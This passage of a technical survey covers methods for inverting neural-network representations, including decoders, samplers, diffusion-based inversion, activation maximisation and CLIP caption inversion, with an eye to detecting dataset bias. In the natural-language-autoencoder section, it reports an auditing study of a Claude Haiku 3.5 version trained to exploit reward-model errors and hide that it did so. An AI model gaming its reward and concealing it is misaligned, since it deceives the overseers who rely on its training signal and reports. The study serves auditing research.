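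The results are compatible, because the search accepts any image whose representation matches. If changing the colour barely changes the representation, an image with the wrong colour can match almost as well as one with the right colour. The decoder, however, uses even slight differences in the representation that tend to go with a colour.

The image made of shape s, background g and lighting r, with z = 0.7s + 0.3g, shows how far apart the two methods can be. Suppose that in natural images each of the three follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that shape and lighting have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because people photograph this object mostly outdoors. Background is unrelated to either. Among all images with z = 1, the average lighting is then

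E[r | z = 1] = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.35 / 0.58 ≈ 0.60

The ideal decoder returns a lighting of 0.60. The search returns whatever lighting it started with, or 0 if it penalises large values. Neither result is wrong. The layer is invariant to lighting, but z still helps to predict lighting because of a regularity in the photographs.

Decoders can guess an object's usual colour. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on descriptors of greyscale images, they often coloured grass and sky correctly. The colours reconstructed from AlexNet are not only guesses of this kind, because a decoder that gave each object its usual colour would have made the blue apple red or green.

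The error figures from the two original papers cannot settle the dispute because Mahendran and Vedaldi's 8.5% for the last layer is a distance between representations, while the decoder's 58% is a distance between images. In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox measured both kinds of error for the search and for a new decoder. Each cell below gives the image error first and the representation error second.

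| Method | CONV5 | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 71% / 19% | 80% / 19% | 82% / 16% | 84% / 9% |
| Decoder from 2015 | 35% / not given | 51% / not given | 56% / not given | 58% / not given |
| Decoder from 2016 | 43% / 37% | 55% / 48% | 61% / 45% | 63% / 29% |

At FC8, the search finds an image whose representation is close to the target but whose pixels differ from the original almost as much as an unrelated photograph's would. A decoder trained on pixels alone has the opposite weakness. For FC6, one such decoder had an image error of 46% but a representation error of 79%, so an average of pre-images may not itself be a pre-image. When the researchers repeatedly fed this decoder's output back through AlexNet and decoded the result, the pictures quickly drifted from the original.

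A low pixel error does not guarantee a good picture either. Shifting a pattern of black and white stripes by one stripe makes every pixel wrong, while a plain grey image has only half the error. The 2016 decoder is therefore trained to match the photograph's pixels, match its representation at CONV5, and produce images that a discriminator, another network trained to tell reconstructions from real photographs, classifies as real. The results were sharp and kept the main colours and positions even when decoded from FC8, and several rounds of encoding and decoding barely changed them. However, the discriminator penalises blur, so blur in these images no longer marks what is uncertain.

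When someone is looking for a bias, the decoder is more likely than the search to pick up a faint trace of a background or token. The search is better at showing which parts of the input could change without changing what the later layers receive.

### What training keeps in modern encoders

Developers often build on an encoder, a network someone else has already trained to turn images into representations. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) used decoders to compare how much of an image different vision transformer encoders retain. They trained the decoders on 115,000 photographs, again with squared pixel error, to rebuild each image from the patch tokens of the encoder's last layer.

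The main comparison was between SigLIP and SigLIP2, which share a design and a size. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, to fill in hidden parts of images and to match the output of a copy of itself. The researchers scored each reconstruction by passing it and the original through another encoder, either CLIP or a larger SigLIP2, and comparing the two representations. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher with both encoders at all four image sizes tested, from 224 to 512 pixels wide.

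Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra training tasks. This is plausible, but the training data also differed, since SigLIP learned only from English captions and SigLIP2 from captions in many languages. The scores measure how similar an encoder's representations of two images are, and a small metal token might have little effect on those representations.

They also tested five CLIP-type encoders; two versions of InternViT, whose training included alignment with a language model; DINOv2, which learned from images without captions; and SAM, which learned to outline objects. Reconstructions tended to be better when the encoder received larger images and when its training tasks were based on the images themselves. These two factors are hard to separate, because SAM received images 1,024 pixels wide and DINOv2 518, while the CLIP-type encoders received 224. The comparison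 between the two SigLIP models is better evidence about the effect of training, because it used equal image sizes.

#### Changing colours inside the representation

The same researchers then asked whether a simple change to the representation would produce a predictable change in the image. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and looked for a matrix Q that turned the representation of each original patch into that of its recoloured version. The same Q had to work for every patch in every image. They also required that Q leave lengths and angles unchanged and that applying it twice restore the original:

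QᵀQ = I and QQ = I

Suppose a patch's representation had only two numbers, red plus blue and red minus blue. Swapping the colours would leave the first number unchanged and reverse the sign of the second. Q does much the same with 768 numbers, keeping some directions and reversing others. Allakhverdov and colleagues call Q a rotation, and in places a reflection.

On new photographs, applying Q to the representation and then decoding gave almost the same picture as recolouring the photograph first. The decoder was trained only on ordinary photographs, so it had not learned the swap. A matrix fitted without the two requirements still mostly kept or reversed directions, which suggests that this structure comes from the encoder.

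A second matrix reduced blue to 90% of its strength, and applying it twelve times gave nearly the same picture as removing blue. A third matrix turned representations of greyscale photographs into representations of colour ones. It worked well for skin, grass, trees and sky, whose colours vary little. Allakhverdov and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder has learned the usual colours of things. An explanation that assumes less is that the encoder only distinguishes grass from skin, and the matrix learned their usual colours from the colour photographs used to fit it.

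If a hospital token also corresponded to a simple matrix, an investigator could add or remove the token inside a network and see whether the diagnosis changed. The colour experiments examined only the reconstructed image, so they did not test whether such a change affects a classifier's output.

### Turning a language model's representations into words

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a representation for each token at every layer. Researchers now train decoders that turn these representations into ordinary language. One type, the activation oracle, takes representations and a question, such as what style the model is writing in. It learns to answer from examples with known answers. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) extends this approach to models that generate images.

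*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest counterpart to an image decoder. The decoder rebuilds a text of up to 64 tokens from the representation of the text's last token, and a separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. With representations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the answers scored 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method tested.

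If a representation leaves the date of an awards ceremony open, a text decoder cannot average the possible dates the way an image decoder blurs pixels. It may write only that a ceremony took place, or it may give a specific wrong date that looks just like a correct one.

#### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a decoder that needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a representation z in the place where the model would normally receive a word, and writes a short description t. The second, the reconstructor, reads only t and tries to recover z. Training reduces the average squared distance between z and the reconstructor's answer R(t):

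L = E‖z − R(t)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions, and training makes those with a smaller error more likely.

This formula does not require t to be readable, and in some early experiments the descriptions became garbled. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, and during the main training they penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. They report the share of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖z − z̄‖², where z̄ is the average representation. This share is 0 for a method that always predicts z̄ and 1 for perfect recovery. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of the main training.

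Like the search for a pre-image, this method measures the error between representations. But a description is not a pre-image, because the method relies on the reconstructor and never runs the description through the original model to check whether it produces the same representation.

#### A fault traced to training data

The method has helped expose a behavior that a model learned from faulty data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for one such conversation and found references to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. Across five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions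 repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

This led the researchers to suspect that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. They searched the data and found such pairs. This fits the definition of dataset bias, because subtle signs of a foreign speaker predicted a foreign-language answer in training but should not do so in use. But the strange answers were already visible, so the decoder helped explain a known fault rather than discover a new one.

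In a second case, the model kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem although its own calculations gave 24. The researchers had suspected the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they report that the descriptions helped them trace the behaviour to its training data.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description for a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

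*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the training goal. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the representation, but the description can still be wrong about what the representation does. For example, "the user is Russian" and "the answer will be in Russian" might identify the same state equally well. The distinction mattered little in this case because either description would have led the researchers to the same data, and the faulty pairs they found there are much stronger evidence than the descriptions.

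A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these errors and hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator then had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new decoder and in under 3% with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

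The result depended on the layer's depth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained that decoder on a layer just before the middle of the model. Decoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often named individual habits but never mentioned reward models.

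## Sampling the many images behind one representation

A decoder trained on squared error blends all the images that could have produced a representation into one average picture. A sampler instead draws separate images from the same set, so an investigator can compare many possible originals. Researchers usually treat features that the samples share as encoded in the representation and features that vary as discarded.

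The image made of shape s, background g and lighting r, with z = 0.7s + 0.3g, shows that this rule is only a rough guide. The example again assumes that each property has mean 0 and variance 1 in natural images, and that shape and lighting have a correlation of 0.5. The spread in the table is the standard deviation.

| Property | Weight in z | Spread in all images | Average when z = 1 | Spread when z = 1 |
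|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape s | 0.7 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.39 |
| Background g | 0.3 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Lighting r | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The samples would have similar shapes. Their backgrounds would vary slightly more than their lighting, even though the layer responds to background and ignores lighting. So if a property varies between samples, z constrains it only weakly, but the layer may still respond to it.

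A representation may not encode a property that stays the same across samples, because the property may be common in images generally. If 90% of the X-rays in a collection show a metal token, five samples will all show one 59% of the time, even if the representation contains no information about tokens. If only 30% of the X-rays show one, the chance falls to 0.2%. Researchers therefore have to compare the variation among samples with the variation among images in general.

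### Sampling one pixel at a time

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, built a sampler that produces an image from left to right and top to bottom. For each pixel, it estimates the probability of every possible value, given the representation and the pixels it has already produced, and then picks a value at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole image:

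p(x | z) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, z)

Training minimises the average of −log p(x | z), which makes the real images as probable as possible given their representations. Minimising squared error is the special case in which p is a bell curve centred on a single image, with the same width in every direction. The sampler isn't limited to that shape, so where a pixel could be black or white, it can pick one and then choose the remaining pixels to fit.

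Nash and colleagues trained small classifiers, each with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, on three collections of small images: handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. Samples from the first layer were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Samples from the third layer varied much more, especially for CIFAR-10, but kept the colours and the structure of objects. The handwritten-digit network classified 99.6% of test images correctly, yet even its final class scores preserved the style and slant of the writing. A network can evidently be very accurate without discarding information its task doesn't need.

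Samples can also show details that are lost in an average. In another experiment, the digits appeared at random positions and angles on a larger canvas. One of the networks used global pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each feature map, wherever it occurs. Squared-error reconstructions from its third layer were very blurry. The samples showed digits in many different positions but with the original style and rotation, so the network had discarded only their position.

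To check the samples, Nash and colleagues passed them back through the classifier and measured how far their representations were from the target. For CIFAR-10, samples at the first layer were about ten times closer to the target than the closest training image was. At the third layer, the samples were further from the target than the closest training image was (0.74 versus 0.53). Some of the variety among the third-layer samples must therefore come from sampler errors, which would make the layer seem to ignore more than it does.

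### Measuring how much information a layer keeps

The same sampler provides an estimate of the mutual information between images and representations, which is how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about x:

I(x; z) = H(x) − H(x | z) ≥ H(x) + E[log p(x | z)]

H(x) is the uncertainty about an image before z is known, and H(x | z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. The right-hand side is a lower bound because an imperfect sampler makes images look less predictable than they are. H(x) is the same for every layer, so comparing layers only requires the average of log p(x | z).

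By this measure, the network lost the most information between the first and second convolutional layers, even though the samples from the two layers looked almost the same. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains. An investigator who judges by eye could therefore easily miss the grain that identifies a hospital's scanner, whether or not the network keeps it.

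The network with global pooling kept about 4.5 nats less information than the same network without it. That is enough information to choose among about 90 equally likely possibilities, which is a plausible number of positions for a digit. The figure is uncertain because it is the difference between two lower bounds and depends on how well each sampler learned. A third network, made entirely of fully connected layers, kept about 11 nats less than the one with global pooling but was less accurate (95.0% against 98.9%), so discarding more information does not by itself make a classifier better.

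### Separating what a layer keeps from what it discards

Samplers that work pixel by pixel are slow and have mostly been used on very small images. Rombach and colleagues instead compress each image and sample in the compressed form. Their method has three parts.

1. **An autoencoder** learns a code u = E(x) from which its decoder D can rebuild the image. For most of their experiments, the code has 128 numbers and the image is 128 by 128 pixels. The code contains both what the layer under study keeps and what it discards.

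2. **An invertible network** t takes the code u and the layer's representation z, and computes a remainder v = t(u | z). The remainder has as many numbers as u, and training makes it follow a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) that does not depend on z. It stands for everything about the image that z leaves open.

3. **Sampling** runs the process backwards. The program draws a random v from the bell curve, computes u = t⁻¹(v | z) and decodes it into an image D(u). A new v gives a new image for the same z.

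Researchers need to train the autoencoder only once per image collection and can reuse it for different layers and networks, but they must train the invertible network separately for each layer.

#### The formula and the loss

To train t, the program needs the probability of a code u given z. It knows the probability of v, because v follows a standard bell curve, and converts one into the other with the change-of-variables formula:

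p(u | z) = p(v) / |det ∇t⁻¹(v | z)|, where v = t(u | z)

The determinant in the denominator measures how much t⁻¹ stretches space around v. If t⁻¹ stretches a small region to three times its volume, the same probability spreads over three times the space, so the density falls to a third.

Training minimises −log p(u | z), averaged over the training images. For one image this is

ℓ = ½‖t(u | z)‖² − log |det ∇t(u | z)| + constant

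The first term is small when t maps codes close to zero. Minimising it alone would make t map every code to zero, and v would then contain no information. The second term prevents this by penalising t for squeezing different codes together.

The background g in the three-number image shows how the two terms balance. If t can only shift and scale g, then v = (g − a) / b and the average loss is E[(g − a)²] / 2b² + log b. This is smallest when a is the mean of g given z and b is its standard deviation. For z = 1, a is 0.52 and b is 0.92. Inverting t gives g = 0.52 + 0.92v, so v = −1, 0 and 1 give backgrounds of −0.40, 0.52 and 1.44. The corresponding shapes are 1.60, 1.21 and 0.81, because 0.7s + 0.3g must equal 1.

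A real invertible network is a stack of simple steps, 20 blocks in most of these experiments. A block splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

x₁′ = x₁ · a₁(x₂, z) + b₁(x₂, z)

x₂′ = x₂ · a₂(x₁′, z) + b₂(x₁′, z)

Here a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂ are ordinary small networks. To undo the block, the program uses x₁′ to recover x₂, and then x₂ to recover x₁, so it never has to invert the small networks. The determinant is the product of all the scaling factors. Between blocks, the program shuffles the numbers so that each one can influence the others.

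Two weaknesses matter for finding a bias. The autoencoder compresses about 49,000 numbers into 128, so it may lose a small metal token, and every sample would then lack the token even if z encoded it. The loss also never compares the representation of a finished sample with z, so a sample may not be a true pre-image of z.

### Image quality at different depths

Rombach and colleagues compared the quality of their samples with that of Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 decoder, which they retrained on the same photographs of animals. They used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*. To compute it, a program passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image classifier, and takes the representations from a late layer. It then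 calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

If the representation had only one number, this would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Lower values are better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

| AlexNet layer | Samples (Rombach and colleagues) | Decoder from 2016 |
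|---|---|---|
| CONV5 | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| FC6 | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| FC7 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| FC8 | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Class probabilities | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The difference is small up to FC7 and within the margin of error at FC6. It becomes very large at the class probabilities, where the decoder no longer produces anything like a photograph. The samples hardly get worse with depth because the sampler fills in missing information with plausible details. If z specifies only "wolf", the sampler can still produce a sharp wolf in a believable forest, but that would not be evidence that the network had encoded a forest.

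FID compares whole sets of images, so it doesn't check whether a sample matches the representation it was generated from. It is also an unreliable guide to the quality of individual images. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) studied an image generator. When it ran for more steps, its pictures scored better individually, but its FID got worse. About two thirds of the increase in FID arose because the generated pictures had simpler compositions than the real photographs, which often showed cluttered scenes.

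### Colour fades during training

Rombach and colleagues also used their method to follow what a network encodes as it learns. They trained SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, to recognise handwritten digits. The digits and their backgrounds were coloured at random, so colour did not help with the task.

To measure each property separately, the researchers trained a second invertible network that rearranges the code u into groups of numbers, one each for the digit, its colour and the background colour. It learned these groups from pairs of images that shared a property, such as two different digits on the same background colour. The researchers then held v fixed, used representations z from many different images, and measured how much each group varied. Dividing that variation by the variation when both z and v change gives the share of the property's variance that z explains.

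| Training steps | Digit | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.57% | 38.44% |
| 36,000 | 36.08% | 2.76% |

After 4,000 steps, samples from one representation showed different digits on the same background colour. After 36,000 steps, they nearly always showed the right digit, and the colours varied. Most of the change happened between 10,000 and 15,000 steps, and the representation encoded more about the digit as the network's accuracy rose.

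Even before training, the representation mostly reflected the background colour. Colour is present directly in the pixels, most of which belong to the background, whereas the network has to learn to recognise shapes. Some of what a representation encodes may therefore be left over from the network's initial state rather than learned from the training data.

The network discarded the colours before its last layer, although it could have kept them until then and ignored them there. The experiment supports the method, because the samples changed as one would expect from a network learning to ignore a useless property. It did not include a version in which colour predicted the digit, so it does not show how visible a learned colour bias would be. The percentages are more useful for comparing stages of training than as absolute measures, since 36% was enough for the samples to show the right digit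 almost every time.

Nash and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated information for ordinary handwritten digits. The information in every layer rose and later fell during training. A network trained on only 100 images, which it had largely memorised, kept considerably more information. If this holds more widely, irrelevant details should be easier to find in networks trained on too little data.

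### Sampling with diffusion models

Diffusion models, the basis of many image generators, made it possible to sample larger and more realistic images. During training, a program adds random noise ε to a photograph x, and a network h learns to estimate that noise from the noisy photograph and the representation z by minimising ‖h(x + ε, z) − ε‖. To sample an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same z.

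Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used this method to study self-supervised networks. Many researchers had assumed that these networks' representations were unaffected by changes such as cropping and recolouring, because the training rewards ignoring them.

A self-supervised network usually has two parts during training. The backbone, here a ResNet50, produces 2,048 numbers, and a small network called the projector processes them. The training goal applies only to the projector's output, but developers discard the projector after training and build on the backbone. Images sampled from the projector's output varied a lot, as expected from a representation that ignores many changes. Images sampled from the backbone's output closely resembled the original photograph, down to the animal's pose and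 size. Linear probes were also about ten percentage points less accurate on the projector than on the backbone.

Bordes and colleagues then changed the photograph and checked whether the samples changed with it. Samples from the backbone changed to match when they made the photograph grey, zoomed in or altered its colours, but not when they shifted it vertically. This is better evidence of what the representation contains than similarity among samples alone. Grey photographs are rare, so a sampler that keeps producing them must be getting the greyness from the representation.

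Samples from a ResNet50 trained with labels varied more than those from the self-supervised backbones. They kept the rough colours of the background but little of its content, while the self-supervised samples preserved backgrounds in detail. A classifier built on a self-supervised backbone therefore has ready access to background information.

Bordes and colleagues checked how well the samples matched their targets by computing each sample's representation and ranking 50,000 validation photographs by how close their representations were to it. A rank of 1 means the original photograph was the closest. The original's average rank was 1.00 for two of the self-supervised networks, 1.01 and 1.16 for two others, and 5.65 for the network trained with labels. They attribute the last figure to training with labels, which packs images of the same class close together, so a small error can change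 which photograph is nearest. Even so, some of the extra variety in that network's samples may come from a poorer match.

A sampler's results also depend on the images it was trained on. A sampler trained on ImageNet could not reproduce street scenes drawn as flat coloured regions. A second sampler, trained on such drawings but using representations from the same unchanged network, reproduced them almost perfectly, so the representations already contained the necessary information. Someone investigating an X-ray classifier would therefore need a sampler trained on X-rays, and that sampler might repeat regularities from its own training images.

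Other researchers have adopted both the technique and the rule for interpreting its samples. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses the same sampler to show what a newer self-supervised network encodes. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) describes an image by its CLIP representation and a separate noise image that accounts for the rest, much like z and v. Given both, the decoder reproduces the original, and adding randomness produces variations that show what CLIP left out. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) applies sampling to a diffusion network's own internal representation. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) continues the work on samplers guided by self-supervised representations,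 using photographs of churches and faces.

### FeatInv

Bordes and colleagues used representations already averaged over all positions in the image. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) instead used the last feature maps before that averaging, which still show where things are in the image. For a ResNet50, these maps form a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position.

The diffusion model is MiniSD, an existing text-to-image generator whose parameters stay fixed. A trainable copy of some of its layers receives the feature maps, enlarged to fit MiniSD's internal grid, and adds its outputs to those of the original layers. These additions start at zero, so the generator is unmodified when training begins, and the copy gradually learns to steer it. Every image uses the same text prompt, which asks only for a high-quality picture. Training took about two days on two graphics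 processors for each network.

The researchers tested ResNet50 and two newer networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt and the vision transformer SwinV2, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured how closely representations matched by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They also checked whether the network's top class for the photograph was among its top five for the sample. The "class name only" column shows how often the network's top five included the right class for images that MiniSD made from a class name, without feature maps.

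| Network | Cosine similarity | Class in top five | Class name only | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 87% | 89% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 94% | 92% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 95% | 93% | 11.6 |

Neukirch and colleagues describe the match for the two newer networks as very good. The class figures are weak support for this, since a picture made from the class name alone scores about as well. Cosine similarity is more informative, but a value of 0.61 means the two representations are still about 52 degrees apart. Samples for ConvNeXt and SwinV2 looked close to the originals in content, layout and colour, while those for ResNet50 often had the right objects in the right places but different colours and textures.

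The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the networks' representations. Training seems to play a part, because another ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure reached a similarity of 0.50. But the sampler for the original ResNet50 may also have learned less well. ResNet50 ranked the original class in its top five for 94% of samples made from SwinV2's representations, compared with 87% of samples made from its own.

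Similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.18 when the sampler received only averaged feature maps. Neukirch and colleagues compared feature maps position by position, and averaging removes the information about where each object belongs. Their result is consistent with the near-perfect ranks that Bordes and colleagues found by comparing averaged representations with each other.

FeatInv has so far been applied only to natural images. Using it on X-rays would require a suitable diffusion model, and every new network or layer needs its own sampler.

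### Changing the representation and keeping the rest fixed

Samplers can also show how a change to a representation affects the picture, if the random part stays the same. Rombach and colleagues altered a photograph of a Siamese cat almost invisibly so that a ResNet took it for a mountain lion. They combined the altered photograph's representation z with the original photograph's remainder v, so any difference in the picture came from z. Reconstructions from deeper layers looked less like a cat and more like a mountain lion. In a similar test by Bordes and colleagues, a slightly altered photograph of a dog produced a lion in samples from a network trained with labels. Samples from self-supervised networks still showed a dog until the alteration was large enough for people to see.

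Bordes and colleagues also edited representations. They took a photograph of a dog wearing clothes, looked up its nearest neighbours in a self-supervised backbone, and found the numbers that were most often active among them. Setting these numbers to zero removed the dog and the background from the samples, leaving only a variety of clothes. A similar edit removed or replaced a background. The method worked less well for networks trained with labels.

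Neukirch and colleagues used a more systematic version of this for ConvNeXt. They split the feature maps for photographs of indigo buntings into three components and reduced one component at a time to a quarter of its strength. For each component, they generated five pairs of images. The two images in a pair used the same random noise, but only one included the reduction. The typical difference between them showed which parts of the picture the component affected. The first component affected the bird's head and breast, the second the sky or background, and the third branches and leaves. The network thus encodes the bird's surroundings separately from the bird, although the pictures alone do not show whether it uses the surroundings to name the species.

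### Checking every sample

None of these image samplers guarantees that a sample has the target representation. *REPA-G* (2026) steers a diffusion model towards chosen features while it generates an image. With this method, an ordinary diffusion model failed to follow the target images, but models trained to align their internal features with a vision encoder's reproduced the chosen features almost perfectly.

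*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter procedure for language models. A small decoder proposes many texts for a given representation z. The program runs each text through the original model and keeps only those whose representations lie within a chosen distance ε of z. The accepted texts are therefore pre-images of z up to that tolerance, even if the decoder is unreliable.

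The researchers tried this on a small transformer trained to count how often a letter occurs in a string. For a string in which g occurs three times, the accepted texts from an early stage all asked about g, but some contained four g's. One processing step later, only texts with exactly three remained. In the next layer, at the position where the model gives its answer, the count was still three but the letter could be almost anything, so the model had largely discarded the letter. The researchers confirmed how this information moved through the model by replacing internal representations and observing how the answer changed.

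Checking each sample cannot reveal pre-images that the decoder never proposes. If the decoder always writes g, the representation will seem to encode g even when other letters would fit equally well. Huang and colleagues therefore added noise to z to vary the proposals, enumerated possible inputs in one experiment, and constructed counterexamples by hand to test their conclusions. They also set the tolerance ε by judgement, adjusting it until the accepted texts had something clear in common. The larger ε is, the more a property must change the representation to count as encoded.

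## Images that excite a unit or class, and recovered training examples

Inverting a representation begins with a particular input, but researchers also use "inversion" for two procedures that don't. Activation maximisation creates an input that makes a chosen unit's activation or class's score as high as possible. Recovery from weights tries to extract the training examples from the network's parameters.

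| Procedure | Starting point | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting a representation | One input's representation | What does this layer keep of this input? |
| Activation maximisation | A unit or a class | What raises this unit's output or this class's score? |
| Recovery from weights | The trained parameters | Which examples did the network learn from? |

If a hospital's metal token appears in a reconstruction of one X-ray, that suggests the layer kept the token from that X-ray. A token in an image made for the class "pneumonia" suggests that tokens raise the pneumonia score. A token in a recovered training example suggests only that the training data contained tokens, whether or not the network relies on them.

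### Arms on dumbbells

Mahendran and Vedaldi use almost the same search for activation maximisation as for inversion. The penalties on the image stay, but the distance to a target representation gives way to

−⟨Φ(x), w⟩ / Z

Here w is 1 for the chosen unit and 0 for all others, so the product is that unit's output. Z sets the scale. Making this term smaller makes the output larger.

Suppose an image is described by its shape s, background g and lighting r, and the output is 0.7s + 0.3g. A program could search for the image that maximises this output minus a penalty of ½(s² + g² + r²), which gives s = 0.7, g = 0.3 and r = 0. The background appears in the result because it raises the output, and the search shows this without using any photographs.

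Mordvintsev and colleagues made such images for whole classes. Like Mahendran and Vedaldi, they started from noise and favoured images whose neighbouring pixels were correlated. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

In their post, the researchers suggested that the network had perhaps never received a picture of a dumbbell without an arm, but they did not report checking the training images.

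*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) later tested the dumbbell class in a different way. The researchers collected 30 pictures of arms and found the direction in a layer that best separated the representations of these pictures from those of random ones. They then measured whether a small step in that direction would raise the dumbbell score of each dumbbell photograph. By this measure, arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. The test supports the claim that such networks respond to arms, but it does not show why.

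For some other classes, researchers examined the training images. The method in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) makes limited changes to a photograph so that a classifier assigns it to a chosen class. Changes towards "tench", a fish, added human fingers, and many training photographs of tench show anglers holding up their catch. Changes towards "white shark" added cages, which protect the divers who photograph sharks. Changes towards "granny smith", an apple, added text, and 90 of the 1,300 training images for that class (7%) contain a watermark. A feature can therefore affect a classifier without appearing in nearly every example, so dumbbells without arms could have been fairly common in Google's training images too.

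*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) applies activation maximisation on a larger scale. The researchers split the late-layer features that support each ImageNet class into components. For each component, they made an image that excites it and compared that image with the training images that excite the component most. When a component looked spurious, they searched for real photographs containing only the spurious feature, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. The collection covers 100 classes, including dumbbell. The features came from one adversarially trained network but also misled other ImageNet classifiers. The researchers take this as a sign that the training set is mainly responsible.

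### DeepDream

Mordvintsev and colleagues also tried choosing only a layer and strengthening whatever it already responded to in a photograph, a variant that became known as DeepDream. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes DeepDream's goal as maximising the length of the layer's representation, ‖Φ(x)‖. If one unit outputs 1 and another 0.1, the gradient of ½‖Φ(x)‖² gives ten times as much weight to the first, so strong responses tend to grow fastest. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more birdlike, which strengthens the response to birds at the next step, until a detailed bird appears. Mahendran and Vedaldi's version, which they call caricaturisation, instead fixes the weights according to the original photograph.

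Amplifying a low layer covers the photograph in strokes and simple ornaments, while amplifying a high layer produces complex features or whole objects. Horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, and birds and insects appear among leaves. *Explaining Explainability* applies a similar search to the direction for "car" in a ResNet-50. Earlier layers produced many box-like shapes but nothing recognisable as a car, and later layers produced whole sections of cars.

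Mordvintsev and colleagues say that one set of DeepDream pictures contains many animals because the network was trained mostly on images of animals. DeepDream can therefore suggest what a training collection contained, but it is a poor test for bias. A network that has learned to recognise animals should respond to them, and the procedure magnifies weak responses that might have had no effect on the classification.

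### Images that match a caption

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes to maximise. CLIP can compare an image with any caption, so Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, searched for images that match captions of their own. For a caption p, their program maximises

cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − α TV(x) − β‖x‖₁

V and T are the halves of CLIP that turn images and text into representations, and cos is the cosine similarity between those representations. A is a random change, such as a small rotation, a colour shift or added noise, and the program picks a new one at every step. A picture of a nurse should still match "nurse" after such a change, but a meaningless pattern of pixels might not. The other terms penalise total variation and large pixel values. The image grows from 64 to 224 pixels wide during the 3,400 steps.

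To look for gender associations, the researchers used different random starts to make 100 images for each of ten captions. A second CLIP model then labelled each image "man" or "woman".

| Caption | Labelled "woman", out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A thief, dangerous person, criminal | 4 |
| A person with a low-paying job | 3 |
| A person with a high-paying job | 4 |
| A successful student in university | 2 |
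| A nurse in the pediatric ward | 100 |
| A kindergarten teacher in the colorful classroom | 100 |
| A midwife in the delivery room | 100 |
| A firefighter at the scene of a blazing fire | 1 |
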